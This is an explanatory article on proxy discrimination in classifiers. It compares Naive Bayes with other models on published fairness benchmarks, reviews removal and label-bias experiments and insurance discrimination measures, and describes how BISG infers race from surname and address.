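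In the same data, racial composition had an association of 0.48 with the crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions, which Yeom and colleagues call bias amplification. Some or all of this increase may come from how they measure association. Predictions vary less than actual crime rates, so the same difference between communities makes up a larger share of their variation. A model that explained 74% of the variance and reproduced the racial difference exactly would show the same increase.

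They found much weaker proxies in a risk score that the Chicago police used to predict involvement in shootings. None of the components they found had both an association with race of at least 0.04 and an influence above 0.05. But they had no access to the police model, so they studied a linear imitation that explained about 80% of the variance in its scores. The imitation would have left out any interactions between features in the original.

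In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) treat a tree model as a program and examine its intermediate calculations, such as a condition or a subtree. They measure how strongly each result is associated with the sensitive attribute. They then replace a person's result with that of a randomly chosen person and record how often the final decision changes. A calculation is a proxy in use if both the association and the frequency of changed decisions are high enough.

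In one experiment, a tree predicted income from the Adult data, with marital status as the sensitive attribute. The feature "relationship" was an obvious proxy. After it was removed and the tree was retrained, the new tree contained a different proxy, a combination of age, sex and capital losses. Inspecting the original tree would not have revealed this proxy, because it appeared only after retraining.

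Inspecting a model can reveal proxies that are not apparent from its decisions. The companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), describes a bank that offers loans to people in mostly white zip codes. To hide the pattern, the bank also makes offers to residents of mostly Black zip codes who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. The offers can then be unrelated to race, with a decision gap of zero, even though the bank still uses zip code to infer race. The condition on zip code remains visible in the tree.

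Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements for proxy use. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so it can find proxy use in one program but not in another that always makes the same decisions. The search may also miss many calculations that each have little influence but together have a lot, which is a particular concern for models made of hundreds of trees.

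| Model | How it sets weights | What redundant proxies do | Whether combinations can reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Each from that feature's own counts | Each keeps its full weight, so shared information counts repeatedly | Only by adding up features that are informative separately |
| Logistic regression | All together | They share a limited total weight, divided unstably | Yes, through weighted sums; exclusive-or only with an added interaction term |
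| Single tree | No weights; uses the outcome share in each leaf | Later splits add little | Yes, including exclusive-or, if the tree finds the right splits |
| Boosted trees | Each new tree fits the remaining errors | Later trees add only what earlier ones missed | Yes, but the combination may be spread over many trees |

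## Measured gaps of Naive Bayes and other classifiers on the same data

In the employer example, the correct probabilities are fixed, so we can calculate exactly how much of a gap comes from double counting. This isn't possible with real data, so researchers train several classifiers on the same records and compare them. Kamishima and colleagues compared Naive Bayes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the weighted sum of features that best separates the two classes. The three models served as baselines for corrected classifiers, and none received sex as an input.

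For the census data, they used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the people into five parts and making the predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four.

| Data | Classifier | Decision gap (men minus women) | Share of favourable predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (23.5% favourable labels) | Naive Bayes | 0.348 | 32.3% | 82.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 0.172 | 18.5% | 86.2% |
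| | Linear SVM | 0.160 | 17.0% | 86.2% |
| Dutch census (47.6% favourable labels) | Naive Bayes | 0.159 | 49.6% | 78.7% |
| | Logistic regression | 0.171 | 42.2% | 81.9% |
| | Linear SVM | 0.158 | 40.4% | 81.7% |

On the Adult data, the gap for Naive Bayes is about twice as large as for the other two classifiers. The file has 15,696 people, so the chance error in each gap is below one percentage point, too small to explain the difference. On the Dutch data, the three gaps are within 1.3 points of one another, with Naive Bayes in the middle.

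The gap in the labels themselves is about 19 points in the full Adult file. Naive Bayes widens it considerably, and the other two models narrow it a little. In the Dutch data the label gap is about 30 points, and all three models roughly halve it.

### Differences and ratios

Part of the difference on Adult arises because Naive Bayes predicts high incomes more often. Logistic regression makes 18.5% favourable predictions. If two thirds of the people are men, its gap can be at most 0.28, even if all of those predictions go to men, so it could not have reached 0.348. The limit for Naive Bayes, which makes 32.3% favourable predictions, is 0.48.

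A ratio of the two groups' rates is less sensitive to this. Kamishima and colleagues do not list the rates for men and women, but they follow from the overall rate r, the gap g and the share of men q:

- men: r + (1 − q) × g
- women: r − q × g

The next table assumes that men make up two thirds of the Adult subset, as they do in the full file, and half of the Dutch data. These shares closely reproduce the paper's values for a second measure, the normalised mutual information between prediction and sex, so they are probably about right. The label row for Adult also assumes that the subset has the same label gap as the full file.

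| Data | | Favourable, men | Favourable, women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Labels | 30.0% | 10.5% | 0.35 |
| | Naive Bayes | 43.9% | 9.1% | 0.21 |
| | Logistic regression | 24.2% | 7.0% | 0.29 |
| | Linear SVM | 22.3% | 6.3% | 0.28 |
| Dutch census | Labels | 62.6% | 32.7% | 0.52 |
| | Naive Bayes | 57.6% | 41.7% | 0.72 |
| | Logistic regression | 50.8% | 33.7% | 0.66 |
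| | Linear SVM | 48.3% | 32.5% | 0.67 |

Naive Bayes is still the most unequal of the three on Adult, but by a smaller margin. The order is the same whatever share of men is assumed, because for a given share the ratio depends only on g/r. On the Dutch data, Naive Bayes is the least unequal.

Naive Bayes has a larger gap than logistic regression on the Adult data because it predicts high incomes for far more men but only slightly more women (9.1% against 7.0% for logistic regression). About 95% of its additional favourable predictions go to men.

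Logistic regression amplifies the disparity on Adult when it is measured as a ratio, but not as a difference. Its ratio of 0.29 is further from equality than the labels' 0.35, while its difference of 0.172 is smaller than the labels' difference. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the ratio and finds that logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting and a neural network all made the disparities in Adult worse, except that the decision tree did not worsen the one for ethnic origin. Naive Bayes is therefore not the only classifier that amplifies disparity by this measure.

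Two more recent results on Adult show that the gap and the ratio can disagree about which classifier is closer to equality. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a gap of 0.170 and a ratio of 0.078 for a standard classifier, which implies favourable predictions for about 18% of men and 1.4% of women. In *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026), the boosted-tree program LightGBM gives favourable predictions to 44.5% of men and 14.4% of women in the test data. LightGBM's gap of 0.30 is much larger than the standard classifier's, but its ratio of 0.32 is much closer to equality.

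### How much of the difference is due to the overall rate

The best comparison would lower the threshold of logistic regression until it also predicted high incomes for 32.3% of people. Kamishima and colleagues did not do this for their baselines, but a rough estimate is possible. If the ratio of women's to men's rates stayed at 0.29, the gap for logistic regression would rise from 0.172 to 0.30. If the odds ratio stayed constant instead, the gap would rise to 0.27. Naive Bayes's higher overall rate of high-income predictions would then account for between half and three quarters of the difference between the two classifiers' gaps.

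The LightGBM result fits this estimate. With men making up two thirds of the data, LightGBM predicts high incomes for about 34% of people, slightly more than Naive Bayes. Its gap of 0.30 is not far below 0.348. The comparison is rough because the two papers prepared the data differently and because, if sex was an input to LightGBM, some of its gap comes directly from that input.

### What double counting may contribute

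Naive Bayes can easily double-count evidence in the Adult data. Kamishima and colleagues one-hot encoded every categorical feature, which produces columns that depend on one another. Adult also contains both marital status and relationship. Anyone listed as a husband is married, so several columns encode the same fact, and Naive Bayes counts each as separate evidence. These columns also reveal his sex, and husbands in these data are more likely than other people to have high incomes.

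Double counting could also explain why the model predicts so many high incomes. With 23.5% favourable labels, the prior odds are 3.26 to 1 against a high income, so a person's features must together favour a high income by a factor of more than 3.26. If Naive Bayes counted all the evidence exactly twice, a true factor of 1.81 would be enough, because its square is above 3.26. More people would then pass the threshold, even though every feature is exaggerated equally. In the Dutch data, where the prior odds are 1.10 to 1, the same doubling would lower the required factor only from 1.10 to 1.05.

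This would fit the near-equal gaps on the Dutch data, which also have one-hot columns. It also means the overall rate and double counting are not necessarily rival explanations for the Adult result, since double counting may cause the overall rate. On Adult, the model predicts the rarer class too often, the opposite of the error that *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* describes.

Kamishima and colleagues also tested the three classifiers on synthetic data with features that do not overlap. They drew 20 yes/no features independently at random for each of 10,000 people. Two of these features determined group membership, apart from a little noise, and all 20 determined the label used for training. Over 100 pairs of training and test sets, the average absolute gap was 0.183 for Naive Bayes and 0.189 for both logistic regression and the SVM.

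Naive Bayes produced no extra gap when the features were independent. But half of the synthetic labels were favourable, so the prior odds were also even, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of overlapping features from that of uneven classes. The features were also not quite independent within each class. Among people with a favourable label, someone who lacks one helpful feature is more likely to have the others. This may be why Naive Bayes predicted the type of label it was trained on with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for logistic regression.

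The gaps, overall rates and accuracies in these experiments were measured, but the role of marital status and relationship is inferred, as is the link between double counting and the high rate of favourable predictions. Removing one of the two features, retraining Naive Bayes, and comparing all the models at the same overall rate could test both inferences.

### Law students and schoolchildren

*Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared Naive Bayes with a decision tree, a neural network and an SVM on five education datasets. The largest describes 20,798 candidates from US law schools in 1991, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. The decision gap between white and non-white candidates was 0.525 for Naive Bayes, 0.237 for the neural network, 0.200 for the tree and 0.005 for the SVM.

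Naive Bayes again predicts the rarer outcome, failing, too often. About 89% of candidates passed, but the published accuracy figures imply that Naive Bayes predicted a pass for only about 77%, and the neural network for about 94%. The SVM had almost no gap because it predicted a pass for nearly everyone.

Overall accuracy hides one advantage of Naive Bayes, which correctly identified about 73% of the candidates who failed, compared with 35% for the neural network. But it also wrongly predicted that many non-white candidates who passed would fail. The equal opportunity gap, measured among candidates who passed, was 0.467 for Naive Bayes and 0.124 for the neural network, so the difference is not confined to candidates who failed.

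On the other four datasets, the sensitive attribute was gender, and Naive Bayes gave female students the higher rate of favourable predictions each time.

| Data | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Neural network | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reading scores (PISA) | −0.032 | −0.020 | −0.077 | −0.002 |
| Indian colleges | −0.133 | −0.128 | −0.133 | 0.053 |
| Portuguese schools | −0.051 | −0.038 | −0.063 | 0.015 |
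| Online learning records | −0.261 | −0.127 | −0.211 | −0.221 |

Naive Bayes has the largest gap in the online learning records and ties with the neural network for the largest in the Indian data. The neural network has the largest gap in the other two datasets. Each result comes from a single split into training and test data, and the Indian test set has only about 40 students, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

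### Baselines from other papers on corrected classifiers

*Fairness-aware Naive Bayes Classifier for Data with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Boulitsakis-Logothetis, 2022) uses more recent census data, from California in 2018. Its baseline is Gaussian Naive Bayes, which fits a normal curve to each feature. It measures the gap between the highest rate of favourable outcomes in any advantaged group and the lowest in any disadvantaged group. For predicting an income above $50,000, with race as the sensitive attribute, the gap was 0.295 in the labels and 0.422 in the predictions. For predicting employment, with groups defined by race and sex together, it was 0.178 in the labels and 0.300 in the predictions.

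Naive Bayes widened the largest gap in both tasks. The paper also averages the ratio of disadvantaged to advantaged rates over all pairs of groups. For income, this average fell from 0.70 in the labels to 0.63 in the predictions. For employment, it rose from 0.86 to 1.02, which is almost exact equality, even though the two most extreme groups moved further apart.

These figures compare the gap in Naive Bayes's predictions only with the gap in the labels. The paper presents its fairness results for logistic regression, trees and SVMs as scatter plots, without numbers. Gaussian Naive Bayes fits a normal curve to categorical features, so some of the widening may come from that poor fit rather than from double counting.

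Varley and Belle (2019), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*, trained logistic regression, Gaussian Naive Bayes and an SVM on the German credit data, with and without sex as an input. Naive Bayes was by far the least accurate. They suggest strong correlations between the features as a plausible cause but did not test this. They show the gaps in a chart. The differences are hard to interpret because the validation sets held 800 people in total, about a third of them women, so the chance error in each gap is around three percentage points. Without sex as an input, the gap for logistic regression was only slightly above 0.036.

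The most recent baselines come from *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes* (Junior, Yussif and colleagues, 2026). Gaussian Naive Bayes had a gap of 0.137 between the sexes on Adult, 0.370 between racial groups on the COMPAS reoffending data, and 0.044 between the sexes on the Framingham heart study, in the opposite direction. The paper includes no other standard classifier.

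The Adult figure is also not comparable with the 0.348 from Kamishima and colleagues. About 59% of the people in this test set have high incomes, compared with 24% in the original data, apparently because the data were resampled to balance the classes. Naive Bayes predicted high incomes for only about 29% of people in this test set, so it does not always predict too many high incomes on Adult.

### Recent benchmarks

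Most head-to-head evidence on Naive Bayes comes from the Adult, Dutch, German credit and law school datasets, which are all about 25 years old or older. The Dutch result contradicts any general rule based on the twofold difference on Adult from the same paper.

In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues compare Gaussian Naive Bayes with logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on US mortgage applications from 2021, with and without race as an input. They argue that lenders looking for a less discriminatory model should compare different types of model before fine-tuning one of them. A lender could include Naive Bayes in such a search with little effort.

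Other recent comparisons omit Naive Bayes but show how much gaps vary among classifiers that do not share its independence assumption. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) found gaps between white and Black people of 0.023 for logistic regression, 0.047 for gradient boosting, 0.049 for linear discriminant analysis and 0.064 for a random forest. Linear discriminant analysis also uses a weighted sum of features and accounts for correlations between them, yet its gap was about twice that of logistic regression. So a twofold difference between two classifiers is not by itself evidence of double counting.

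The same type of classifier can also give very different results on the same dataset. On the original Adult data, *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a gap between the sexes of 0.193 for a random forest, 0.172 for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.014 for logistic regression. Kamishima and colleagues measured 0.172 for logistic regression, about twelve times as much. Differences in preparation and settings can matter more than the choice between Naive Bayes and logistic regression, so a gap from one paper is a poor benchmark for a model in another.

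## How much of the measured gap proxies account for

To isolate the effect of proxies, researchers can keep the data and classifier type fixed and change one thing, usually by removing a feature and retraining.

### Removing the group

Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on four datasets, with and without the sensitive attribute, and measured the decision gap by ten-fold cross-validation.

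| Data | Gap with the sensitive attribute | Gap without it | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points | 84% |
| Adult | 16.5 | 16.7 | 101% |
| Communities and Crime | 40.1 | 38.1 | 95% |
| Dutch census | 34.9 | 17.9 | 51% |

On Adult, removing sex made no detectable difference, since the tiny increase is within chance error. The changes on German credit and Communities and Crime could also be due to chance, since the files have only 1,000 and 1,994 records. In Communities and Crime, each record is a US community, and the sensitive attribute is whether its share of Black residents exceeds a cutoff. The file also has columns for the shares of other ethnic groups, which make this attribute easy to reconstruct.

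The Dutch data are the exception. With sex as an input, the tree's gap was larger than the 30-point gap in the labels. Removing sex halved it to 17.9 points, so about 17 points came from the direct use of sex, which the other features could not replace. The remaining gap is close to the 16 to 17 points that Kamishima and colleagues measured for their three classifiers, which did not receive sex either.

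Proxies don't necessarily cause all of the gap that remains after the sensitive attribute is removed. In the employer example with one proxy, the whole remaining gap exists because address stands in for the group. In the university example, 12 points of the model's 15.6-point gap would have remained even if the selectors had been even-handed. A removal test doesn't separate the effect of proxies from the gap that would exist under even-handed selection.

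Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, repeated the removal test on 29,825 people from Adult. The table gives their estimates of the ratio of the two groups' favourable rates, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

| | Women's rate divided by men's | Foreign-born rate divided by native-born |
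|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.36 (0.34–0.39) | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) |
| Logistic regression with sex and origin | 0.25 (0.21–0.30) | 0.51 (0.41–0.60) |
| Logistic regression without them | 0.27 (0.23–0.31) | 0.56 (0.46–0.66) |
| Random forest with sex and origin | 0.32 (0.27–0.37) | 0.58 (0.52–0.61) |
| Random forest without them | 0.32 (0.28–0.38) | 0.58 (0.48–0.68) |

Besse and colleagues conclude that discarding the protected attributes does not make the predictions fairer, but overlapping intervals are weak evidence of no change. The errors of the two versions are probably correlated, as in the pricing test that Huang and Hooker examined, so a direct test of the difference could detect a smaller effect. Still, the intervals rule out a large improvement for women. Even the upper limits, 0.31 and 0.38, are far below 0.8, the ratio that US authorities use as a rule of thumb for acceptable differences.

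### Removing the features that correlate with the group

Kamiran and Calders dropped sex and then its proxies, the one, two, three or more features most correlated with it, and retrained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and Naive Bayes each time. Both the gap and the accuracy typically fell.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) checked how much group information is left after such a removal. They removed sex, age, race and marital status from the Adult data, along with every feature that correlated above 0.35 with any of them. Six features remained: years of education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours.

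This removal lowered the AUC of classifiers predicting sex from 0.94 to about 0.80. Their accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%, compared with 68% for guessing "male" for everyone. No single remaining feature correlates strongly with sex, but together they form a fairly strong proxy. Clerical work and weekly hours were among the most predictive features.

Cornacchia and colleagues also trained seven ordinary classifiers to predict income from each version of the data. All seven were less accurate after the correlated features were removed; XGBoost's accuracy, for example, fell from 87.0% to 83.8%. The equal opportunity gap fell for four classifiers and rose for three, and its average fell from 5.3 to 4.7 points. Only about 165 women in the test set had high incomes, so each gap has a chance error of around four points. The experiment shows that group information survived the removal, but not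 whether the removal changed the gap.

The loss of accuracy suggests that removal also discards legitimate information. Older people earn more partly because they have more experience, and a model without age cannot use this. But lower accuracy does not prove that the lost information was legitimate. If the labels are unfair, a model that stops copying the unfairness will match them less well. Kamiran and Calders calculate the minimum cost for a classifier that starts out matching every label. If the overall rate of favourable predictions has to stay the same, each point by which the gap narrows costs this much accuracy:

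2 × (share of group 1) × (share of group 0) points

With the group sizes in Adult, this is 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.44 points of accuracy per point of gap. Part of the accuracy loss therefore follows arithmetically from narrowing the gap, and a removal experiment does not separate this part from the loss caused by removing useful information.

To test whether the models still used what they could infer, Cornacchia and colleagues altered each rejected person's profile to produce 100 versions that the model accepted. They then used a separate classifier to predict whether each version described a man or a woman. With the full data, the predicted sex changed more often for women's profiles than for men's, by 67 to 74 percentage points. After the removal, the difference fell to 40 points for logistic regression and 18 for the SVM, but rose from 71 to 92 for a neural network.

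This test comes closer to measuring use. But most high earners in Adult are men, so almost any change that makes a profile look like a high earner's, such as longer working hours, also makes it look male. A model that relied only on legitimate predictors could produce many such changes too.

### When the labels are biased

Removal experiments start from labels of unknown fairness, whereas Ceccon and colleagues added a known amount of bias by flipping training labels. They flipped between none and all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, using seven datasets and eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, and repeated each experiment ten times. They did not change the test data, so the measured gap reflects the original labels.

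The next table lists the combinations by proxy strength (sAUC). The results are from logistic regression, except those for the two medical image datasets, which required neural networks.

| Data and sensitive attribute | sAUC | Equal opportunity gap, no labels flipped | 20% flipped | All flipped | Decision gap, none → all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
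| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.12 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 → 0.27 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.15 → 0.23 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.25 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.62 → 0.70 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.40 |
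| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.10 |

The chest X-rays show most clearly that strong proxies need not cause a gap. A neural network can predict a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, yet with the original labels the equal opportunity gap was only 0.01. Men and women had similar rates of recorded disease (41% and 40%), so sex was of little use for predicting the labels. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped all the positive labels of women, sex became a strong predictor of the labels, and the gap rose to 0.48.

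The Adult dataset, split by sex, followed the same pattern. Flipping all of women's favourable labels cut the model's detection rate for high-earning women from 53% to 5% but barely changed the rate for high-earning men (61% before, 60% after), because proxies let the model apply the false labels to women alone. A random forest and an SVM gave nearly the same results. Flipping only a fifth of women's favourable labels still raised the gap to 0.21, the same as leaving women out of the training data.

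When proxies are weak, the model cannot distinguish the groups well, so label bias against one group affects predictions for everyone. On COMPAS, flipping all of Black defendants' favourable labels reduced the share of non-reoffenders the model correctly identified from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. The gap stayed about the same because the model now missed most non-reoffenders in both groups. A small gap after label bias therefore does not show that the bias was harmless.

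The number of changed labels does not explain the difference between datasets. Flipping all of women's favourable labels changed fewer than 4% of the records in Adult, because few women in that dataset have high incomes. It changed more than 5% of the records in Folktables, but the gap there rose by only four points.

The link between proxy strength and damage is clear when damage is measured by the equal opportunity gap, but much weaker when it is measured by the decision gap. On Adult, the decision gap by sex rose by only 7 points, because the model already predicted high incomes for few women. The largest rise, 21 points, was on German credit, which has only moderate proxies. The German results are very uncertain, because each test set had about 100 people, of whom roughly 20 were in the disadvantaged group.

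Ceccon and colleagues also varied proxy strength within a dataset, because the eight combinations differ in many ways and so cannot establish that proxy strength causes the difference. On Adult and Folktables, they removed features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the group, and retrained the model after each removal. As the remaining proxies became weaker, the equal opportunity gap grew less with label bias, and this change was larger on Adult. In a separate test with the original labels, removing only the strongest proxy for marital status from Adult reduced both gaps considerably, but the same step on Folktables had almost no effect.

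These experiments support the view that much of the harm from proxies comes from transmitting label bias. They do not show how much of the gap in a real model arises this way, because nobody knows how biased the original labels are. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell bias in the data from a real difference between groups. sAUC does not provide the answer either, because it measures only whether group information is available. Huang and Hooker make the same point about pricing, where predicting the group from the features shows that proxy discrimination is possible, but not how much occurs in a particular model.

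### What to expect from Naive Bayes

These experiments did not include Naive Bayes, but the employer example gives an idea of how it might behave. Suppose 60% of each group does good work, and the test from the earlier example depends only on work quality, so 75% of good workers and 25% of poor workers pass. The employer also has the five proxies.

If managers rate everyone correctly, the proxies get no weight. Naive Bayes follows the test, and the equal opportunity gap is zero.

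Now suppose managers give poor ratings to a third of the good workers in group 0, whatever their test results. Each proxy again has a likelihood ratio of 1.38. The false ratings also make the test less predictive, because some people with poor ratings are good workers who pass. Passing multiplies the odds by 2.14 instead of 3, and failing divides them by 2.6. A surplus of three proxies changes the odds by a factor of 2.63, just enough to outweigh either result. Among good workers, Naive Bayes hires 98% of group 1 and 6% of group 0, a gap of 0.92.

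A model with correct probabilities for the same biased ratings would still predict a good rating for everyone who passes the test and a bad rating for everyone who fails. A member of group 0 who passes has a 55% chance of a good rating, and a member of group 1 who fails has a 33% chance. At a threshold of 0.5, group information therefore never changes a decision, and the gap among good workers would still be zero.

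In this example, the proxies carry weight because the labels are biased, and double counting makes that weight enough to outweigh the test. With only one proxy, Naive Bayes would also follow the test. If managers gave poor ratings to everyone in group 0, even the model with correct probabilities would reject almost all of them. An experiment like that of Ceccon and colleagues, with Naive Bayes added and mild label bias, could show whether the same happens with real data.

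### Inferring race or predicting default better

Label bias is a smaller concern when the outcome is mortgage default, which is fairly easy to record. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to compare traditional models of default with machine learning. They distinguish two ways a better model can change the differences between racial groups. The model can triangulate race, which means inferring it from the permitted features, or it can use its greater flexibility to describe more accurately how those features relate to default.

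A hypothetical example shows how a model's flexibility alone can widen a gap. A lender has 600 borrowers, 200 each with a large, medium and small deposit. Their default rates are 2%, 2% and 8% respectively. Within each deposit size the rates are the same for both racial groups, so race adds nothing to the prediction once the deposit is known. A model that fits a straight line predicts 1%, 4% and 7%, while a flexible model predicts the true rates.

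| | Large deposit | Medium | Small | Average prediction, straight line | Average prediction, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 people | 170 | 50 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Group 0 | 120 people | 30 | 150 | 4.3% | 5.0% |

The difference between the groups rises from 0.6 to 2.0 points, although the flexible model gains nothing from inferring race. The straight-line model had overcharged people with medium deposits, most of whom belong to group 1.

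In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, Fuster and colleagues conclude that most of the unequal effects in the mortgage data came from flexibility, not triangulation. The effects appeared in the interest rates lenders offered to approved borrowers, but machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in who got a mortgage at all.

This result concerns the change from one type of model to another. A traditional model can already use proxies, as the removal experiments with logistic regression show, so the baseline includes whatever that model infers about race. Proxies could therefore explain much of the gap even though triangulation explains little of the change.

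### Proxy discrimination as a share of price variation

Insurance researchers have developed a way to separate the two directly. They start from the expected cost of a policyholder with features x in group s, written μ(x, s). *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* explains what happens when an insurer leaves the group out. The 2022 paper writes the resulting price, called the unawareness price, as an average over the groups:

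unawareness price = Σs μ(x, s) × P(s | x)

The factor P(s | x) is the probability of each group given the features. The insurer never calculates it, but an accurate model uses it implicitly. To stop this inference, the insurer can replace P(s | x) with fixed weights, such as each group's share of all policyholders. The features then affect the resulting price, called the discrimination-free price, only through their relation to cost within each group.

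Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turn the idea into a measure. They accept as free of proxy discrimination any price of the form c + Σs v(s) × μ(x, s), where c is a constant and the weights v(s) are not negative and add up to at most 1. Proxy discrimination is the distance from the actual price to the nearest acceptable one:

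PD = smallest average squared difference from an acceptable price / variance of the actual price

PD is 0 if the price is itself acceptable and 1 if no acceptable price explains any of its variation.

In their worked example, a feature x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability of belonging to group 1 (s = 1) is x, and the expected cost is 1/2 + x + s. Leaving out s gives the unawareness price, 1/2 + 2x, because x also stands in for the group. The nearest acceptable price is 1 + x. The two prices differ by x − 1/2, which has a quarter of the variance of the unawareness price, so PD = 1/4.

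In the example, the average value of x is 2/3 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 0. The groups' average prices differ by 4/3 if the insurer uses the group, by 2/3 if the group is removed, and by 1/3 if the insurer is also prevented from inferring it. Proxy inference therefore accounts for half of the gap that remains after removal. The other half arises because people with high values of x cost more in either group.

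The same subtraction applies to each customer. Someone with x = 0.9 pays 0.4 too much, whichever group they belong to, because their features are typical of group 1. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) uses the term "proxy vulnerability" for a similar difference, between the unawareness price and a price that takes the sensitive variable into account.

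PD can differ greatly from the decision gap. In the earlier example, a bank approves everyone with a long credit history, and the decision gap is 0.60. But a long history predicts repayment equally well within each group, and the bank's predicted probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a PD of zero. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) generalizes this result by constructing a model that is free of proxy discrimination but fails all three of the most common criteria for fairness between groups, including equal rates.

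The employer's first model is the opposite case. Address is unrelated to ratings within each group, so the only acceptable prediction is a constant, and PD = 1.

The measure works for any numerical prediction, so it can also separate the two effects in Naive Bayes. In the employer example, the model uses five proxies and a test, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 do well in the original ratings. PD is 0.08 for the correct probabilities, because most of their variation comes from the test, and 0.58 for the Naive Bayes probabilities. Any accurate model would infer the group from these proxies to some extent, and double counting causes the rest of the increase.

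Lindholm and colleagues also divide PD among the features, for instance with Shapley values, which assign each feature its average contribution over all orders of adding the features. On real insurance data with ethnicity as the protected attribute, they found substantial proxy discrimination for one ethnic group and identified the variables that contributed most to it.

PD takes the recorded outcomes as given. Suppose the employer's managers marked down everyone from the south, whatever their group. Address would then predict ratings within each group, and PD would count the penalty as legitimate, even though most of the people it affects are in group 0. PD also requires an estimate of μ(x, s), which depends on knowing the group of at least some people in the data, and companies often do not record it.

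## Measuring the gap when group membership is itself inferred by Naive Bayes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, and outside mortgage lending its rules generally also forbid them to ask applicants their race. Anyone checking car loans or small business loans for a racial gap therefore has to estimate each applicant's race first.

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address using census tables. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009) developed it for health plans in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* and validated it on 1,921,133 members of one plan. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later adopted it, and BISG estimates supported a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally in 2013. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New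 York are now also considering tests that use inferred race.

### Race as the class

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, describe BISG as a Naive Bayes classifier. Race is the class, and surname and place are the two features:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(place | race)

The sign ∝ means that one still has to divide by the sum over all races. By Bayes' rule, the first two factors together are proportional to P(race | surname), which the Census Bureau tabulates for common surnames. The formula therefore usually appears as

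P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The last factor is the share of all people of that race who live in the place. Here is an example with invented numbers for an applicant named Marlow in a country with two groups.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all Marlows who belong to the group | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Share of the group that lives in the applicant's district | 0.020 | 0.005 |
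| Product | 0.0060 | 0.0035 |
| Product divided by the sum of both | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Based on the surname alone, the probability of group 0 is 0.30, so group 1 is more likely. Members of group 0 are four times as likely as members of group 1 to live in this district, which raises the probability of group 0 to 0.63.

### When people with the same surname live close together

The multiplication assumes that surname and place are independent given race. In the example, 2% of group 0 live in the district, so BISG applies the same 2% to group 0's Marlows. If those Marlows are mostly one extended family and 6% of them live there, the correct probability is 0.84. If they come from another part of the country and only 0.5% live there, it is 0.30.

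*An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) gives a real example of surname and place being related among people of the same race. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) attributes this kind of dependence partly to the broad census categories. "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and other origins, who have different surnames and live in different places. Surname and place both depend on national origin, so they are not independent given race. The employer's proxies violated the independence assumption in the same way, because both depended on the group.

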